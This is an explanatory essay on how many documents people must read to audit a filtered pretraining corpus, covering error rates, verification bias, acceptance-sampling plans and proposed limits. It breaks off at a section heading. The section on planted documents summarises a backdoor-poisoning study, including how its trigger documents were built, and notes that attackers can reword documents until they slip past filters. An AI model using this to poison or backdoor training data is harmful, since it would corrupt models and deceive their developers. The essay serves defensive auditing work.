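# How Many Documents Must People Read to Audit a Filtered Pretraining Corpus?

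## What a filtered corpus is and what an audit of it can measure

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. A developer collects a corpus, typically hundreds of millions of web pages, papers and other documents, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage, including some the developer would rather it did not have. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests.

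Many developers now filter the corpus before they train on it. The filter is an automatic procedure (a keyword list, a trained classifier or both) that selects which documents enter training. Different projects filter out different material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out "not safe for work" material and scrubbing personal data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to remove text about AI systems, to test whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed technical biology relevant to biological weapons.

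Developers filter data before training because the safeguards they add afterwards are fragile. A user can often get past a model's refusals with the right prompt, and anyone who has a copy of the model's weights can remove the refusals with further training. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the same project, argues that a would-be bomb-maker gains little from a model that never learned how bombs are built, even if it answers every question. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that classifier-based filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still prefers it while robust post-training safeguards are lacking. The experimental evidence for filtering out this kind of knowledge is fairly strong. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and the filtered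 ones resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the unwanted biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. The filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

Another argument for filtering concerns oversight. Nobody can read what a trained model has learned directly from its internals, but people can read the documents in a corpus, so they ought to be able to audit a curated one. They can audit any single document by reading it. For a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, the audit depends on how much they can infer statistically from the few thousand they will read.

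### The filter and its two piles

The pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues is an English-language web collection of 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document. Their filter targets what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, rather than weapon recipes. This knowledge is the technical background, fairly harmless in itself, covered by a public multiple-choice test named WMDP-Bio. For this corpus, a "harmful" document is one that contains such knowledge.

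The full filter has two stages. To build the keyword list for the first stage, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as proxy material. On a second pass, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. The team then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the team's labelled biology papers were in proxy papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some are as specific as "filoviruses", but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", are common in harmless text. A document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into training. String matching takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the corpus.

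Documents with two or more terms go to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. It splits long documents into chunks and gives each chunk a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the chunk is proxy material. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter discards the whole document. In a smaller corpus used for the final phase of training, a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

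O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removes any document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million documents, and left about 375.4 million for training the model. The team preferred removing too much to missing harmful text. *Alignment Pretraining* made the same choice, and its keyword list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

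### Four cells and four rates

A filter can make two kinds of error. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, explains that a target document the classifier misses remains available for ordinary training, while a false alarm removes potentially useful text. Sorting documents by whether they are targets and whether the filter removed them gives four cells.

| | Retained pile | Discarded pile |
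|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A: missed | B: caught |
| Harmless | C: rightly kept | D: wrongly removed |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Residual-harm rate = A / (A + C), the share of the retained pile that is harmful.
- Over-removal rate = D / (B + D), the share of the discarded pile that the filter should have kept. It equals one minus the filter's precision.
- Benign loss = D / (C + D), the share of all harmless documents in the original corpus that the filter removed.
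- Recall = B / (A + B), the share of all harmful documents in the original corpus that the filter removed.

Each of the first two rates describes a single pile, so readers can estimate it from a random sample of that pile. Benign loss and recall depend on both piles, so an auditor has to sample both and weight the results by the pile sizes, which the developer knows exactly.

Recall and the residual-harm rate are easy to confuse, and the link between them runs through prevalence, the share of the original corpus that was harmful before filtering. Write h for prevalence, R for recall, d for the share of the corpus that the filter discards and r for the residual-harm rate. Out of every document in the original corpus, a fraction h(1 − R) is harmful and slips through, and a fraction 1 − d is kept. Hence

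r = h(1 − R) / (1 − d).

A very good filter and a very bad one can therefore leave the same residual-harm rate. For example, suppose a filter discards 8.42% of documents and leaves a residual rate of 0.083%. It caught 98% of the harmful documents if they made up 3.8% of the original corpus, but only about 24% if they made up 0.1%.

Prevalence is usually unknown, but an auditor can do without it. The caught documents make up a fraction hR of the corpus, and also a fraction dP, where P is precision. Substituting gives

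R = dP / (dP + (1 − d)r),

in which everything on the right is either a known pile size or a rate that readers can estimate from one pile.

### The strong filter in numbers

On a test set, O'Brien and colleagues measured a precision of about 44% and a recall of about 98% for the keyword list. If both figures held in the corpus, 44% of the 34.5 million discarded documents, or 15.2 million, were harmful. These would be 98% of all the harmful documents, so there were about 15.5 million to begin with, a prevalence of 3.8%. The remaining 2%, about 310,000 documents, would still be among the 375.4 million retained. That is a residual-harm rate of about 0.08%, or one document in about 1,200.

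| Millions of documents | Retained pile | Discarded pile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.31 | 15.19 | 15.50 |
| Harmless | 375.11 | 19.33 | 394.44 |
| Total | 375.42 | 34.52 | 409.94 |

These figures give an over-removal rate of 56% and a benign loss of 4.9%. The count of missed documents is sensitive to small changes in recall. With the unrounded values, 44.02% and 98.21%, the count falls to about 277,000, so a difference of a fifth of a percentage point in recall changes it by about 33,000 documents.

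A larger difficulty is that a filter's precision on a test set may not hold in the corpus, because precision depends on the mix of documents being filtered. Harmful documents made up 36% of the test set (10,809 of 30,330), a far higher share than on the web. Adding web pages to the test set lowered the keyword list's precision from 58% to 44%. The team also had Llama label 74,865 web pages that the keyword list had flagged, which are a better guide to the corpus. Llama labeled 8,538 of them, or 11.4%, as on target. Its labels may be wrong in either direction, but the gap between 11% and 44% is too large to ignore. O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Among the documents they looked at from the closing-phase corpus, even the two-stage filter had removed a news item on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball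 tournament that the pandemic cut short.

Replacing 44% with 11.4% changes most of the results. The filter would have caught 3.9 million harmful documents and, at 98% recall, missed about 80,000. The residual-harm rate drops to 0.02%, the over-removal rate rises to 89% and the benign loss rises to 7.5%. If recall on web pages were 80%, the filter would have missed almost a million harmful documents, and the residual-harm rate would be 0.26%. None of these inputs is unreasonable, yet the resulting counts of missed documents differ by up to a factor of twelve. Narrowing that range requires people to read documents the filter retained.

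### Why flagged documents are silent about misses

An auditor with little time may prefer to read documents the filter flagged, since harmful ones are much more common among them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) checked a safety classifier this way in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. The classifier scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and they treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. They had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-label samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents with a score of 5, it rated 2.7% severe and 61% benign; typical false alarms were domain-registration lookups, search-engine spam and safety data sheets. Of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, it rated only three severe.

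This is good evidence that the classifier flags too much. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no information about harmful documents with scores below 3, because neither sample included any. Reading the discarded pile fills in cells B and D of the four-cell table, but it can't show whether cell A holds 3,000 documents or 3 million.

The recall figure for the keyword list has a mild form of the same problem. The list caught 98.02% of the harmful documents in the test set before the team added web pages, and 98.21% afterwards. But all of those web pages came from documents that the list had already flagged, so it was certain to catch them. Adding these 1,027 guaranteed successes to the 9,782 earlier cases accounts for the entire rise. *DETER* reports a related weakness in its own evaluation. The classifier that selects its training data also defines some of its test data, so the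 two sets may share blind spots.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical screening programme in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan finds 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

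The corrected estimate depends heavily on the few cases found in the group that the test passed. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%; with one case, 87%; and with none, 100%. An audit of a corpus has the same weakness, and each case found is scaled up far more. If readers take 1,000 documents at random from the retained pile and find one harmful document, it represents about 375,000 in the whole pile. If the filter caught 3.9 million harmful documents, finding that one lowers the estimate of recall from 100% to 91%.

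Reading only the retained pile is also a mistake if the aim is to measure recall. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a court case often sample only the documents it set aside as irrelevant, a check called an elusion test. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that this can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already coded. If the strong filter missed 310,000 harmful documents, an auditor who assumes that everything it discarded was harmful would calculate a recall of 99%. With the same number missed, recall is 98% if 44% of the discarded documents were harmful, and 93% if 11.4% were.

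### Estimating, deciding and finding

An audit can aim to estimate a rate, decide whether a set of documents passes or fails, or find particular bad documents. What people need to read depends on the aim.

Readers estimate a rate by taking a random sample and reporting the share of defects with a margin of error. Five harmful documents in a sample of 5,000 from the retained pile would give an estimated residual-harm rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 0.23%. For the strong filter, that interval corresponds to roughly 120,000 to 880,000 harmful documents, assuming the readers made no mistakes.

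Acceptance sampling, a branch of industrial quality control, is used to decide whether a pile passes or fails. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularized it, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but testing none would have risked failures in battle. Reading a document doesn't destroy it, but at one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, one reader would need about 3,100 years to read the whole retained pile. The inspector instead fixes a sampling plan in advance, which sets the number of documents to read, n, and the acceptance number, c, which is the most defects the sample may contain if the pile is to pass. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute, stresses that the purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable,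 not to estimate its quality. Outsiders therefore learn little from a developer's report that a pile passed unless the plan and the defect rates it can distinguish are also public.

Random reading is nearly useless for finding individual harmful documents. At a residual-harm rate of 0.08%, a random sample of 5,000 documents contains about four harmful ones, and deleting them leaves about 310,000 others in the corpus. A search guided by classifier scores or new keywords should find far more per hour of reading. Without further design, however, such a search can't estimate the rate for the whole corpus, because the searcher chose documents that looked suspicious. Finding fifty harmful documents this way proves that the filter missed some, but the residual-harm rate could still be one in a thousand or one in a million.

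## Setting the limits: how much residual harm and over-removal to tolerate

If readers find nothing harmful in 3,000 random documents from the retained pile, they have good evidence that fewer than one retained document in 1,000 is harmful. Up to about 375,000 harmful documents could still remain. That result is reassuring if the harm is crude language, but it offers almost no reassurance about an attack that needs only a few hundred planted documents. Nobody can say whether 3,000 documents are enough until the developer, or whoever commissions the audit, states the rate of harmful documents that the audit must catch.

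In acceptance sampling, auditors set two rates. A pile should nearly always pass at the tolerable rate and nearly always fail at the higher, rejectable rate. At rates between the two, either verdict is acceptable. Auditors need this gap because they can't realistically read enough documents to distinguish a pile with 0.099% harmful documents from one with 0.101%. The narrower the gap, the more they have to read.

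The tolerable rates of residual harm and over-removal depend on how much a model learns from the harmful documents a filter misses and how much it loses when the filter removes harmless ones. Statistical theory can't determine these rates, but experiments have begun to measure both effects.

### How much a model learns from missed documents

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, varied the share of missed documents directly, in a setting where they knew every document's true label. They used a language model to translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on the combined 1.2 billion tokens. Spanish stood in for the dangerous knowledge. To imitate filters of different quality, they left a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories in the training data and removed the rest.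 They measured the model's loss on Spanish text, which falls as the model gets better at predicting that text.

Loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories stayed in the training data. A model trained after a filter removed 99% of these stories was still better at Spanish than one trained on perfectly filtered data.

That 99% is a recall, and the corresponding residual-harm rate is fairly high. Spanish supplied 718 million tokens and English 466 million, so missing 1% of the Spanish left 7.2 million tokens in a corpus of about 473 million, or 1.5%. The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues has an estimated residual-harm rate of 0.08% of documents, about eighteen times lower. But the estimated 310,000 documents it missed would hold about 370 million tokens, roughly fifty times as much text as the leftover Spanish. How worrying the TinyStories result is for a web corpus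 therefore depends on whether learning follows the share of target text or its amount. The experiment can't separate the two, because the amount of English was the same in every filtered run. A language is probably also easier to learn from a small amount of text than virology is, since every story repeats the same grammar and common words.

The team's second experiment is closer to real filtering. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Those labels are imperfect, and articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Even so, removing the articles labelled as biology left the model only about as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computing power. Shilov and colleagues caution that loss is only a proxy for what a model can do,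 and that much larger models might learn much from the few examples that escape a filter.

*DETER* filtered medical text out of a web corpus, trained models on the remainder, and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on papers from PubMed, a medical archive. The largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text after only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, which is about 80 documents of average web length, or two to three training steps.

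Missing 80 documents would not necessarily undo a filter. The fine-tuning came all at once after pretraining, at a learning rate chosen to make recovery as fast as possible, whereas missed documents are scattered among hundreds of millions of others. The gap to close was also small, since filtering had raised the loss on PubMed text by only 0.21. And the model had not regained the medical knowledge. In the next-largest model, with 521 million parameters, the loss on correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and 1.54 above it by the time the loss on PubMed text had recovered. The model had probably relearned how medical papers are written before it relearned what is in them. This may partly explain why the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which the team judged by test questions, resisted fine-tuning for 300 million tokens.

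### Planted documents: a fixed count and a shrinking rate

The success of some attacks depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models from scratch, three for each combination of model size, quantity of clean text and number of planted documents.

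The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had trained on.

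A fixed count of k documents in a corpus of N is a rate of k/N, which falls as N grows. At 1,200 tokens per document, 250 planted documents would be one in 40,000 in the smaller of those two corpora and one in 870,000 in the larger. In the retained pile of 375.4 million documents, they would be one in 1.5 million. If a developer still uses one in 40,000 as the rejectable rate for that pile, the audit can pass it with more than 9,000 planted documents in it.

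Shilov and colleagues infer from this that larger models need increasingly accurate filters for both mislabelled and malicious text. However, Souly and colleagues tested only planted documents, and ordinary misses probably behave differently. An attacker writes all 250 documents to teach one association, and the trigger need not occur anywhere else, so clean text does little to weaken that association. A set of 250 missed biology papers would cover many subjects and might mention any one fact only once or twice. An attacker can also test different wordings until the documents pass the filter. Planted documents also need not be harmful under the audit's definition, so a reader looking for dangerous biology would be right to pass a page of gibberish.

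The figure of 250 documents comes from one simple attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, or whether a more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Still, 250 is the best available figure for how few documents can matter.

### What imperfect filters still achieve

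The results of O'Brien and colleagues are good evidence that a filter can miss a few documents and still keep a model from learning what it was meant to remove, so a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. They tested their models on proxy questions about biological threats in a multiple-choice form, where the model sees all the options, and a cloze form, where it rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing gives 25% in both.

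| Filter in main phase / final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier / same | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filters lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored about ten points above guessing, so they kept either some knowledge or some skill at eliminating wrong options. The general scores barely changed, and the differences between the filters are small and may be noise.

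The second row matters most for setting limits. The strong filter's residual-harm rate was probably between 0.02% and 0.08%, and the model trained on what it kept did no better than chance on the cloze questions. A model of this size can therefore be trained on data with that rate and still know almost nothing about the filtered subject, at least by this test. This result calls for caution because the documents the filter missed contain fewer than two of the listed terms, so they probably have little technical content. A different filter could miss the same number of documents but let through ones with much more technical content.

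Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, where guessing would again score 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

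In one variant, Chen and colleagues added a second check by a much more compute-intensive model, which had scored best of all their classifiers on synthetic test documents. The combined filter slightly increased harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who sets a minimum test score for the classifier but no maximum residual-harm rate for the corpus could easily approve a filter like this.

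Fine-tuning can also cheaply reverse the effects of successful filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions trained models on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

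Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks would cost about 50 dollars in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. Text datasets can be expensive. According to O'Brien's team, the set of biology papers and test questions behind their experiments reportedly cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Protein sequences, however, are mostly public. Someone who has both the model's weights and a good dataset gains little from the documents a filter missed, so reducing the residual-harm rate from 0.02% to 0.002% would hardly hinder them. A strict limit does more against people who lack the weights or the dataset, including everyone who can use a model only through its developer's website.

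### Candidate limits for the retained pile

No experiment directly establishes a limit, so the rates below are judgements, based on evidence where there is any. The counts are for the 375.4 million documents in the retained pile.

| Kind of harm | Tolerable | Rejectable |
|---|---|---|
| Common offensive text | 0.2% (750,000 documents) | 1% (3.75 million) |
| Specialist dangerous knowledge | 0.02% (75,000) | 0.1% (375,000) |
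| Planted documents, per trigger | 0.000027% (100) | 0.000067% (250) |
| Items that are illegal to hold | none | 0.00000027% (1) |

The limit for offensive text can be loose, because filtering it seems to help less. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. Two other groups had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to attack with certain prompts. O'Brien's team suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but works poorly against propensities such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. If they are right, halving the leftover abuse would change the model's behaviour very little, and the developer has to rely on post-training. The 1% limit mainly guards against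 a filter that has plainly failed. It has the weakest basis of any limit in the table, and a developer building a product for children might reasonably choose 0.1%.

For specialist knowledge, the tolerable rate of 0.02% is the lower estimate for the strong filter, and the rejectable rate of 0.1% is just above the higher estimate. Above that, there is no firm evidence that a model stays ignorant. If the strong filter's recall was much lower on web pages than on the test set, the evidence would support a looser limit, but assuming this isn't justified without reading the documents.

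An average over the whole corpus can hide a failure concentrated in one subject. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, their 650-million-parameter model got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. If text works the same way, a filter that catches nearly everything but misses one pathogen leaves the model's capability on that pathogen largely intact. A 0.1% limit permits 375,000 documents, which could include everything the corpus contains on that pathogen. If the list of truly dangerous subjects is short, each subject should have its own limit, stated as a number of documents.

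If the corpus grows tenfold, a 0.1% limit would allow 3.75 million harmful documents. Nobody has shown whether a model would learn ten times as much from them or whether the extra harmless text would dilute their effect. Until someone does, it is safer to limit both the rate and the number of harmful documents, and to apply whichever limit is stricter.

The training method can instead raise the number of missed documents a developer can tolerate. Shilov and colleagues propose a technique that channels what the model learns from known target documents into a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Much of what the model learns from overlooked target documents goes into the same parameters. In their TinyStories experiment, a model trained on 144 million tokens of overlooked Spanish retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. A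 developer who trained this way could tolerate many more misses if the result holds in models far larger than 64 million parameters.

The limits for planted documents come from the backdoor experiments, in which 100 documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded. They apply to each trigger separately, because 250 unrelated odd documents don't create a backdoor. For material that is illegal to hold, the limit is zero, regardless of what the model learns from it. Reading a random sample can't test either limit at any realistic budget, so both require a targeted search.

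### Candidate limits for the discarded pile

The harm that over-removal does to a model depends less on the over-removal rate than on the benign loss. A filter that discards 0.1% of a corpus can be wrong nine times out of ten and still cost almost nothing. Write u for the over-removal rate and b for the benign loss, with h again for prevalence and d for the share discarded. The wrongly removed documents make up a fraction b(1 − h) of the original corpus and also a fraction ud, so

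u = b(1 − h) / d.

For the strong filter, d is 8.42%, so a benign loss of 5% corresponds to an over-removal rate of a little under 60%. A developer who changes the filter has to recalculate this rate. The formula also shows when a limit is too loose for a filter to fail. Even if every document the strong filter discarded were harmless, the benign loss would be only about 8.4%, so the filter would pass with a rejectable benign loss of 10%, and no one would need to read any documents.

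The acceptable loss depends on what the filter removes. Ordinary web text is easy to replace. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues kept the amount of training constant, so the filtered models trained more on the remaining subjects and became slightly better at general knowledge than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the missing tokens by repeating some of the retained text. Their strong filter, which had an over-removal rate between 56% and 89%, lowered their model's score on general tests by half a point.

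Harmless text close to the target is much harder to replace. Shilov's team compared the filter that removed only biology articles with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. With the stricter filter, the model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 4% of the computing power, slightly below the 5% for the first filter. On the neighbouring subjects, the first filter hurt the model's performance as much as a 7% cut in computing power would have, and the stricter filter as much as a 67% cut. The protein study also found diminishing returns, though without the damage. Removing 42 times as many entries (4.8% of the data instead of 0.11%) made the effect on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large in the 650-million-parameter model.

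Neighbouring subjects therefore need their own limit. The table below gives candidate limits, assuming for illustration that harmless biology and medicine made up 5% of the original corpus, or 20.5 million documents. Its percentages are shares of the 34.5 million discarded documents.

| What the filter wrongly removes | Tolerable | Rejectable |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text of any kind | 60% (21 million documents, about 5% of all harmless text) | 90% (31 million, about 8%) |
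| Harmless biology and medicine | 6% (2.1 million, 10% of the field) | 18% (6.2 million, 30% of the field) |

The first row stays within the range that did little measurable damage in O'Brien's experiment. The second is more of a guess, because Shilov's team tested only the two extremes, keeping the neighbouring subjects and removing them entirely. Many of the listed keywords are ordinary biological terms, so the strong filter could well meet the first limit but not the second. Losses that fall mainly on one dialect or community would also need separate limits, because a corpus-wide average hides them.

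A stricter limit on one pile also makes the limit on the other harder to meet, and the filter in *DETER* shows roughly by how much. The threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. *DETER* used a much lower threshold, which removed 99% of medical documents at a precision of 45%. The F1 score at the first threshold was 0.78, which implies a precision of about 72%. So for every 1,000 medical documents in the corpus, the first threshold catches 850 and wrongly removes about 330 others, while the second catches 990 and wrongly removes about 1,210. Each additional medical document caught means wrongly removing about six more harmless ones. That trade is probably worth making for weapons knowledge, but probably not for offensive text. A developer who can't meet both limits at any threshold needs a better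 classifier.

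## Turning the limits into a sample size

For specialist dangerous knowledge, the candidate limits on the retained pile were a tolerable rate of 0.02% and a rejectable rate of 0.1%. Auditors can respect both limits by reading 9,200 random documents from the pile and passing it if at most four are harmful. A pile at the tolerable rate then passes 96% of the time, and one at the rejectable rate just under 5% of the time.

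The theory behind those two numbers comes from the Bell System, the American telephone company, which made and bought parts in lots of hundreds or thousands. To protect the buyer, Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, defined the consumer's risk as the probability that a lot passes when its share of defects is exactly at the buyer's limit. A worse lot is even less likely to pass. Many combinations of sample size n and acceptance number c give the same consumer's risk, so Dodge and Romig chose the one that required the least inspection on average, including a check of every piece in each failed lot. In their example, lots of 1,000 pieces usually had 1% defects, and the buyer accepted a 10% risk of passing a lot with 5%. The plan with the least inspection was to sample 130 pieces and allow up to three defects, which averaged 164 pieces per lot once the full inspection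 of failed lots was counted. The military's wartime plans later evolved into Military Standard 105D, the subject of *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982).

Nobody can read every document of a failed corpus. The developer has to change the filter and run it again, perhaps delaying the training of a model, so the producer's risk needs a limit of its own. Write p₁ for the tolerable rate, p₂ for the rejectable rate, α for the producer's risk, β for the consumer's risk and X for the number of harmful documents in the sample. A plan (n, c) must then satisfy two inequalities, which Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, write in essentially this form:

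P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α when the true rate is p₁,

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β when the true rate is p₂.

In the calculations below, both risks are 5% unless the text gives another figure.

### The probability that a pile passes

Suppose a share p of a very large pile is harmful. The probability that a random sample of n documents contains exactly x harmful ones is

P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x).

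The probability that the pile passes is the sum of P(0) through P(c). NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* recommends this binomial formula when the pile is so large that removing the sample hardly changes what remains.

Strictly, each document a reader takes out does change the remainder a little, because nobody reads the same document twice. The hypergeometric formula allows for this. In a pile of N documents, of which H are harmful,

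P(x) = C(H, x) · C(N − H, n − x) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Klie and colleagues needed this formula because they worked with batches of 1,000 items and samples of several hundred. They cite a rule of thumb that the binomial is good enough when the sample is less than a tenth of the pile.

For a corpus, the two formulas give almost the same answer. Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of a pile is harmful, and readers find no harmful documents. They must have read about 2,590 documents if the pile holds 10,000, 2,950 if it holds 100,000, 2,990 if it holds a million and 2,995 if it holds 375 million. Once the pile is much larger than the sample, its size has almost no effect on how many documents they must read.

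When p is small, the Poisson formula is simpler still. Write m = np for the number of harmful documents the auditor expects in the sample. Then

P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!.

The risks depend on n and p only through their product, so a plan for one pair of limits can be rescaled for any pair with the same ratio. The limits for offensive text, 0.2% and 1%, are ten times those for specialist knowledge, so 920 documents with c = 4 are enough. This rescaling doesn't work for the discarded pile, where the limits on over-removal were 60% and 90%. By the binomial formula, 20 documents with c = 15 come close to meeting both limits, with risks of 5.1% and 4.3%.

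All three formulas assume that every document in the pile is equally likely to enter the sample, and that readers recognise every harmful document they see. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, made the same assumption about factory inspectors. Readers miss some harmful documents, and harmful documents sampled in clusters provide less information than ones sampled independently, so a real audit needs more reading than the formulas give.

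### When readers find nothing

The smallest plan allows no harmful documents at all. If a share p of the pile is harmful, one random document is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n documents in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. To hold the consumer's risk at 5%, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 at the rejectable rate and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, by the rule of three, if a sample of n documents is clean, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

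Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to correct surgeons who called a new technique safe because nothing had gone wrong. None of the published series of keyhole operations he examined had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, that record was still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12% per operation.

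The next table gives the exact sample sizes for 95% confidence. The reading times are based on one minute per document and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Limit on the harmful share | Documents to read, none harmful | Reading time | Harmful documents the limit allows in the retained pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | 3.75 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 375,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 500 hours | 37,500 |
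| 0.001% | 299,572 | 2.5 years | 3,750 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 25 years | 375 |

One reader can test a 0.1% limit in little more than a week, and a small team can test 0.01% in a month. For lower limits, random reading quickly becomes impractical. The ISO standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) describes the same problem in factories, where users who expect only a few defects per million items find the usual samples prohibitively large. Some accept a higher risk of a wrong decision, and others give up sampling.

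Corpus size matters again when the limit is a number of documents instead of a share. To rule out 250 planted documents in the retained pile with 95% confidence, readers would have to read about 4.5 million documents without finding one, which is 37 years of work. Doubling the size of the pile would double the reading. To rule out a single illegal item with the same confidence, they would have to read 95% of the pile.

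### The cost of allowing no defects

A plan with c = 0 requires the least reading for a given consumer's risk, but it often fails good piles. If a pile's true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, a sample of 2,995 documents contains no harmful ones with probability 0.9999^2,995, or 74%, so the audit fails the pile 26% of the time. At 0.02%, the tolerable rate for specialist knowledge, it fails 45% of the time. A pile passes 95% of the time only if its true rate is 0.0017% or lower, about 1/58 of the limit.

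Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables show the same weakness in factory lots of 1,000 pieces, with a limit of 3% defects and a consumer's risk of 10%. Suppose the factory normally produces 0.45% defects. With c = 0, inspectors check 75 pieces and fail 29% of these good lots. With c = 2, they check 170 pieces and fail only 4%. Inspectors then check every piece in a failed lot, so the plan with the smaller sample requires more inspection overall, an average of 340 pieces per lot compared with 205.

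Allowing more harmful documents doesn't weaken the protection against a bad pile, because the sample grows along with the acceptance number. An audit that reads 31,420 documents and allows 22 harmful ones has the same 5% consumer's risk at a harmful rate of 0.1% as an audit that reads 2,995 and allows none.

### Plans that control both risks

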